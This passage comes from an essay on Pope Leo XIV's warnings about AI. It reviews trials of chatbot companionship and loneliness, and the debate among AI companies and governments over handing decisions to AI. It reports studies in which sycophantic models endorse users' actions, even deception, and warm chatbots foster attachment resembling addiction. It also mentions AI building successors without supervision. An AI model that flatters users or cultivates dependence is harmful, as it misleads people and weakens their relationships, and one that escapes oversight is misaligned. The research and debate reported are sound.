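The trial drew attention mainly for another finding, that the people who used ChatGPT for longest each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to heavy use. Although they adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, a bad month may have made some people both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

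Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the effects of a companion's warmth. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. Then 2,028 adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 had a single conversation. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

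People who used a warm version of the chatbot grew more attached to it. They felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less, though the effect here was mild. Four weeks of daily conversations brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

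The trials conflict less than their titles suggest, because De Freitas and his co-authors measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while the other teams looked for lasting changes. A conversation could make someone feel better for a while without changing how they feel in the long run. In most of the longer trials, people also chatted for only five or ten minutes a day, so these trials provide little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

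### Two weeks without AI

A Stanford-led team tried the reverse experiment, taking AI away from people who already used it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

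The people who went without AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person, and the time they spent working did not change significantly. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. Their general mood and well-being did not change.

About four-fifths of these people had used AI for social purposes, but 84 per cent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Only 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When ChatGPT was unavailable, some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. A man who gets a recipe from ChatGPT has one less reason to ring his mother, even if he never wanted the software as a friend. This fits the Pope's September complaint, which was about relationships in general,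 not companion apps.

One reason for caution is that participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI may have reported becoming more sociable because they expected to. Another is that about 86 per cent of the two-week group finished the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the other group. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

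### Asking whether to leave a partner

In Gallup's survey, twice as many young people had asked AI for advice as had used it as a companion. A woman might ask a chatbot late at night, after a quarrel, whether she should leave her partner. The chatbot's advice would be based only on her account, including the quarrel as she remembers it.

It is also likely to take her side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, people who received flattering advice about a conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than people who received advice without flattery. Yet they trusted the flattering model more and were more willing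 to use it again.

The flattering replies mentioned the other person and his point of view less often, which may explain part of the result. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a related effect in 1,099 people and did not find it. After one conversation, people who had used an affirming model blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral model, and were no worse at seeing his side. The two studies measured different things and may have used different comparison models. If the unflattering model in the 2025 experiments actively encouraged people to think about the other person, some of the gap came from its good advice rather than from harm done by flattery.

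Many people willingly choose a flattering adviser. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled affirming, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice.

The woman can ask a chatbot for advice, as she might ask a sister, without delegating her decision. If she reads the arguments, thinks about them and makes up her mind, the decision is hers. She has delegated it if she would have stayed had the chatbot told her to, and if she could not explain to her partner why she is leaving without mentioning what it wrote. She has information the chatbot lacks, such as how her partner behaved when her mother was ill. If she uses it to reject some of the advice, that is a good sign that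 she is still deciding, as it is for a judge reading a risk score.

Flattery causes a different problem. If she was already inclined to leave, and the chatbot inferred this from her wording and advised it, she has received her own opinion back rather than delegated her decision. She may also believe that somebody impartial has checked that opinion. Her partner could type in his version of the quarrel and get advice from the same chatbot that supports him. Its advice to her can hardly be fairer than the account she gives it, even though readers may rate a model's moral advice as highly as an ethicist's.

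Leo's image of a world of mirrors describes this case better than his phrase about delegating to algorithms. Requiring a human to make the decision would not help, because she did make it. She needs to talk to someone who might disagree with her, preferably someone who knows them both.

### Do people stop wanting each other's company?

Most of the trials measured loneliness, which is a poor test of the Pope's deeper fear. Loneliness is roughly the gap between the company people want and the company they have. A person who stopped wanting friends could become less lonely, and a researcher would record an improvement. So the drop in loneliness that De Freitas and his co-authors found does not refute Leo. By the same reasoning, the loneliness of the companion users in Gallup's survey suggests that many of them still want human company.

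Ibrahim and colleagues found that after discussing a personal problem with an affirming model, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand, and felt less need to talk about the problem again. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used the affirming model became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to the people closest to them. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral model.

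If Leo's fear came true, it would happen this way, as other people came to seem like hard work by comparison. But the difference in satisfaction is small, and users of the affirming model spent as much time with other people as before.

The experiment that took AI away gives better grounds for hope. Of those who described how their social lives had changed, about 19 per cent said they had sought more interaction with others once ChatGPT was gone. Around 42 per cent noticed little or no change. For these mostly practical users, AI seems to have replaced some of their social contact without removing their desire for it.

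People who use chatbots mainly for company may be different. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and this was associated with lower well-being. The researchers measured chatbot involvement and in-person time at the same point, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use had reduced time with people or whether users who already spent little time with others had turned to chatbots. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

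Fang and colleagues found one result that supports Leo's particular concern for people without close relationships. Among participants who socialised little at the start, those assigned to personal conversations socialised less by the end than those who could choose their topics. The effect was small and one of many the researchers looked for, so it could be due to chance.

For these people, though, the alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone. An old widower whose children live abroad may get some comfort from a chatbot, and Leo accepts that simulated care can help. The important thing for the widower is whether the chatbot also encourages him to see other people. In the four-week trial, text-based ChatGPT reminded users of the value of human connection in about 23 per cent of its messages and suggested a social activity in about 15 per cent.

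## How AI companies, governments and bishops responded

News outlets reported Pope Leo XIV's warning of 16 September 2026, as in Peterson's article, but apparently no AI company or government replied publicly. Leo had said only one sentence about algorithms and named no company, law or decision, so there was little to answer. *Magnifica Humanitas* had drawn a far bigger response four months earlier, partly because Leo used it to make demands of the people who build and regulate AI. In November 2026 AI executives quarrelled among themselves over whether AI should make decisions for humanity, but they were not responding to the Pope.

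### What Leo asks of developers and lawmakers

In paragraph 106, Leo defends slower adoption of AI because he thinks the technology is growing faster than the laws and institutions that could govern it. He says this does not mean opposing progress. Besides laws, he wants independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do not give up their responsibility. Otherwise, he warns, the people who control data and computing power will set the rules and present the change as inevitable. Because he is writing about adoption, researchers would not have to slow down. A hospital could follow his advice by testing bed-allocation software for a year before relying on it.

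In paragraph 107, Leo discusses alignment, the attempt to make AI systems follow human values, which the Vatican's English text describes as "the moralization of machines". He does not oppose this, but he thinks it is not enough if the morality is "determined by a few". He asks that people be able to discuss a system's ethical framework openly and judge it by shared standards of social justice. He also wants politicians to be able to slow things down.

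A man with a terminal illness might ask a chatbot how he could get help to die. In the Netherlands a doctor may legally give that help under strict conditions, while in Poland it is a crime. The developer has to decide whether the chatbot explains the law, refuses to answer, or urges him to talk to his family first. Many people will then get the same kind of answer, and few will know that somebody chose it. Leo calls the values behind such choices an "invisible infrastructure".

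Leo's best-known demand, in paragraph 110, is that AI be "disarmed". He means this only partly in the military sense. He also wants to free AI from monopoly and from the race among companies and states for stronger algorithms and larger datasets, and to discredit the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern". In his speech at the encyclical's presentation (Vatican, 2026), he compared AI to nuclear energy, which must serve everyone, and said that decisions about technology must never be separated from conscience.

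Disarmament is the vaguest of these demands. Leo writes that regulation alone is not enough, but he does not say what a company or government would have to do to disarm an AI system, or how anyone could tell whether it had done so.

In paragraph 111 he then appeals to developers, saying that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity and that they should embed values in their work transparently and with responsibility towards the communities it affects. A developer cannot avoid choosing how a chatbot answers the dying man, but she can publish her rule and change it when people give her good reasons. Leo appears to be asking for that, which would resolve the apparent clash with paragraph 107, where he worries about developers imposing their values. He had posted a similar appeal on X in November 2025, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he later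 deleted.

On 21 August 2026 Leo XIV told a meeting of Catholic legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", by protecting users from exploitation, preserving privacy and requiring transparency. He warned that poorer nations could come to depend on richer ones for AI, which would open the way to economic or ideological colonialism. He also said that oversight can take place locally, nationally and internationally, so that no single ideology or interest determines the values in AI systems.

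### Anthropic at the Vatican

Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026). The Vatican's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* reports that the political theologian Anna Rowlands, who spoke beside him on 25 May, called the encyclical a new synthesis of the Church's social teaching. The guests also included Christopher Olah, an atheist who co-founded Anthropic and leads its research into what happens inside AI models.

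In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah began by admitting that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He listed pride and the pressures of commerce, geopolitics and staying at the front of research. He therefore wanted critics outside the industry whom these incentives could not sway.

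Olah also said that computer scientists are not the best people to settle the questions AI raises. Engineers know how to give a model a character, he said, but which character it should have is a question for the humanities, religion and society at large. This is close to Leo's view in paragraph 107. He then asked the Church to help work out how to share the gains from AI with poor countries if it displaces labour on a very large scale, what a flourishing human life would look like once AI is everywhere, and what AI models are.

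Leo writes in paragraph 99 of the encyclical that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain. Olah politely disagreed, treating the question as open. He said his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he does not know what this means. His findings do not refute Leo, because a state can play the role of fear in a machine without the machine feeling afraid.

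Olah asked for much less than Leo does on governance. A company can ignore a critic who says it is failing, whereas the laws and independent oversight that Leo wants could make it stop. Olah's account of the incentives is a good argument for Leo's position, because a company under commercial pressure is least likely to heed critics when doing so would cost it the most.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that even before the presentation, critics complained that the Vatican was tacitly endorsing a powerful AI company. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* calls Olah's appearance a "fundamentally hollow gesture" by a company that wants to look like the lesser evil. It credits Anthropic with refusing the Pentagon's demands over military use, but points out that around the same time the company dropped a promise to pause training if its safety procedures could not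 keep up. Dropping that promise supports Olah's description of the incentives and makes the company a weaker ally for a pope who wants AI development to slow down.

### Praise and ridicule in Washington

Members of the Trump administration responded in different ways. JD Vance, the vice president and a Catholic, called the encyclical "profound" the day after its release but said he had not read all of it, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance* (2026). A year earlier, he had told the columnist Ross Douthat that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the Church was. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) cites this remark to argue that the Church and the populist right have much in common on AI.

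Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, ridiculed the letter on television, saying he had not known that "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's job. America (2026), a Jesuit magazine, treats this as the usual advice to keep to one's own field. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* reports that some people in Silicon Valley said much the same, and replies that Leo studied mathematics and leads a large network of universities. Olah's answer is better because it does not depend on Leo's qualifications. It is that computer science cannot settle how a machine should treat a person.

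The encyclical's effect on policy is harder to establish. Within days, Vance quoted it to Air Force cadets and President Trump signed an AI order he had earlier shelved, according to Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*. The newsletter presents both as signs of the Pope's influence. The speech supports that reading, but the order's timing does not show that Leo had anything to do with it. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the encyclical exposed a vacuum in American leadership, though it grants that the administration had moved fast to harmonise regulation.

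### Would governments choose better values?

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, raised the most serious objection to paragraph 107. In a post quoted by the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026), he praised Leo's focus on human dignity but asked what would stop governments with sweeping power over AI from using it to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". He called this "the real alignment problem". He was responding to the encyclical as a whole, but his question applies most directly to Leo's call for more active political involvement.

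Sacks could have added that companies compete, so someone who dislikes the values in one company's chatbot can switch to another. A government can impose the same values on every chatbot. If the danger is that a few people decide what counts as moral, moving that decision from five companies to one ministry could increase the danger.

Leo's speech of 21 August envisages oversight by local, national and international bodies. Although he did not present this as a safeguard against any one of them dictating a model's values, sharing oversight would make that harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in September, when he told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments.

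Leo's main request in paragraph 107, open discussion of a model's values, is also more modest than Sacks fears. It requires the company to disclose those values, and a law that forces disclosure gives officials little power to censor. The risk of censorship grows when politicians then judge the values by "shared standards of social justice", because someone has to define them. The Dutch and the Poles, for example, have no shared standard on euthanasia, and oversight at several levels would not create agreement between them.

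An open and fair discussion might end with a chatbot that helps the dying man find a doctor willing to perform euthanasia, which Catholic teaching condemns. Leo does not think a majority can make it right. He can still prefer a rule that Catholics are free to contest in public to one that a company wrote in private, but he cannot expect the discussion to reach the Church's answer.

### The quarrel over superintelligent AI

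On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority over to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, and in many cases should (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the statistics show that they are safer.

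Mills also collected public remarks by Amodei. In February he said that people would really want to hand decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical" cases. That month he also said fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

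Executives at other companies had been objecting to the idea of a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a New York Times conference called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, who works for Altman, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people concerned with AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

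Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said the report had confused an AI governing society, which he opposes, with an AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said giving AI more freedom was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives. He would still slow or stop some automation, either to limit job losses or to keep AI from building its own successors without proper supervision.

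He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products no different from his. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report.

Amodei denied wanting humans to surrender free will, which is a more extreme idea than anything in the remarks Mills had quoted. He could reject it and still believe that AI should make life-critical decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address those earlier remarks. His charge against his rivals is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic, since all of these companies sell software that takes over more and more of people's work.

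### Governing society and completing a task

Amodei's distinction depends on how much an AI is in charge of, whereas Leo's depends on whether a decision needs moral judgment. The two men often agree. Neither wants AI to rule a country, and Leo has no evident objection to software that designs a cancer drug, as long as people decide whether to give it to patients.

Leo's view and Amodei's distinction lead to different conclusions about small decisions that affect particular people. Refusing one family's childcare benefit is a much smaller task than designing a drug, and an AI could easily do it from beginning to end. In Leo's view, the family may need mercy, which software does not have. Amodei's distinction gives no reason to keep a person involved in the decision, although he may have other reasons.

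Small tasks also add up. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI settle 50,000 claims a year, and the law does not specify whether a torn receipt counts as proof of payment. If the AI rejects every torn receipt, it has made a rule for the whole country, even though Parliament still makes the law, a minister still answers for it, and nobody has asked a machine to govern. Amodei could reply that voters keep control as long as the minister can see the rule and change it. Leo might accept that under his looser October standard, if families could also appeal.

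Amodei and Leo disagree most clearly about life-critical cases, which Amodei has said he wants to turn over to AI and Leo wants to keep under human control. Self-driving cars are the hardest case for Leo, because nobody has time to approve each swerve. He could say that people control the car by setting its priorities and testing it beforehand. But a hospital that lets software allocate its last intensive care bed could say the same, unless driving differs from choosing between patients in some way Leo has not explained.

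Amodei and Leo both accept that human control can be worth having even when it leads to worse decisions. Amodei says so about the many cases in which he thinks people should stay in charge, and Leo's claim about conscience implies it. Neither has said how much worse the decisions could get before he would change his mind.

### Who gets a say

Amodei's appeal to democracy raises Leo's question in paragraph 107 about who chooses the values. According to the Arms Control Association, Amodei agrees that leaders of AI companies should not decide the technology's future on their own. Anthropic has published the constitution it uses to shape Claude's values, which partly meets Leo's request for openness. The company and a non-profit group once asked roughly 1,000 Americans how they would change that document.

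The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks this falls well short of democracy. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he points out that the company alone decides whether to use what the public tells it, which he considers little more than market research. He also quotes Amodei's remark in February that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution, but that he would not arrange it now because legislatures are so slow. In paragraph 106, Leo also sees that institutions move more slowly than the technology, but concludes that adoption should sometimes wait for them.

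Lovely's deeper objection is that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all. Others had said something similar in May. The campaign group PauseAI complained in *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo* that the race is happening "without democratic consent". In The New York Times' *To understand Pope Leo’s efforts on AI, look at the man* (2026), Ron Ivey, a research fellow at Harvard, called for public conversations about why people are building AI and whom it is for.

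Leo partly agrees with them. In paragraph 109 he says communities must be able to make choices and corrections, and should not merely supervise after others have set the standards. But he does not ask for a vote on whether to build AI, and he told the legislators in August to encourage innovation.

### The Church's own use of AI

Leo writes in paragraph 86 that the Church's social teaching is also an examination of conscience for the Church, which must apply that teaching "especially within its own structures". The Church therefore needs to say whether its own offices delegate human decisions to algorithms.

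The US Catholic bishops set up a task force on AI in September 2026, the same month as Leo's warning. The encyclical probably prompted this more than the warning did, since a bishops' conference seldom creates a new body in response to one sentence in a talk.

Vatican City has had rules on AI since January 2025, when Francis was still pope. They prohibit uses that discriminate against people or manipulate them subliminally, and they set up a commission to monitor the city state's use of AI. Court staff may use AI to organise their work and search for precedents, but only a judge may interpret the law. This rule is clearer than Leo's September sentence because it specifies a decision and who must make it. It doesn't ensure that judges think for themselves, since they could copy an interpretation from the search results.

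The rules also cover very few people. The Catholic Church's educational network has more than 1,400 universities and 230,000 schools, by the Arms Control Association's count, almost all of them outside Vatican City. The rules do not apply, for example, to a teacher at a Catholic school in Chicago whose cheating-detection software suggests giving a student a zero.
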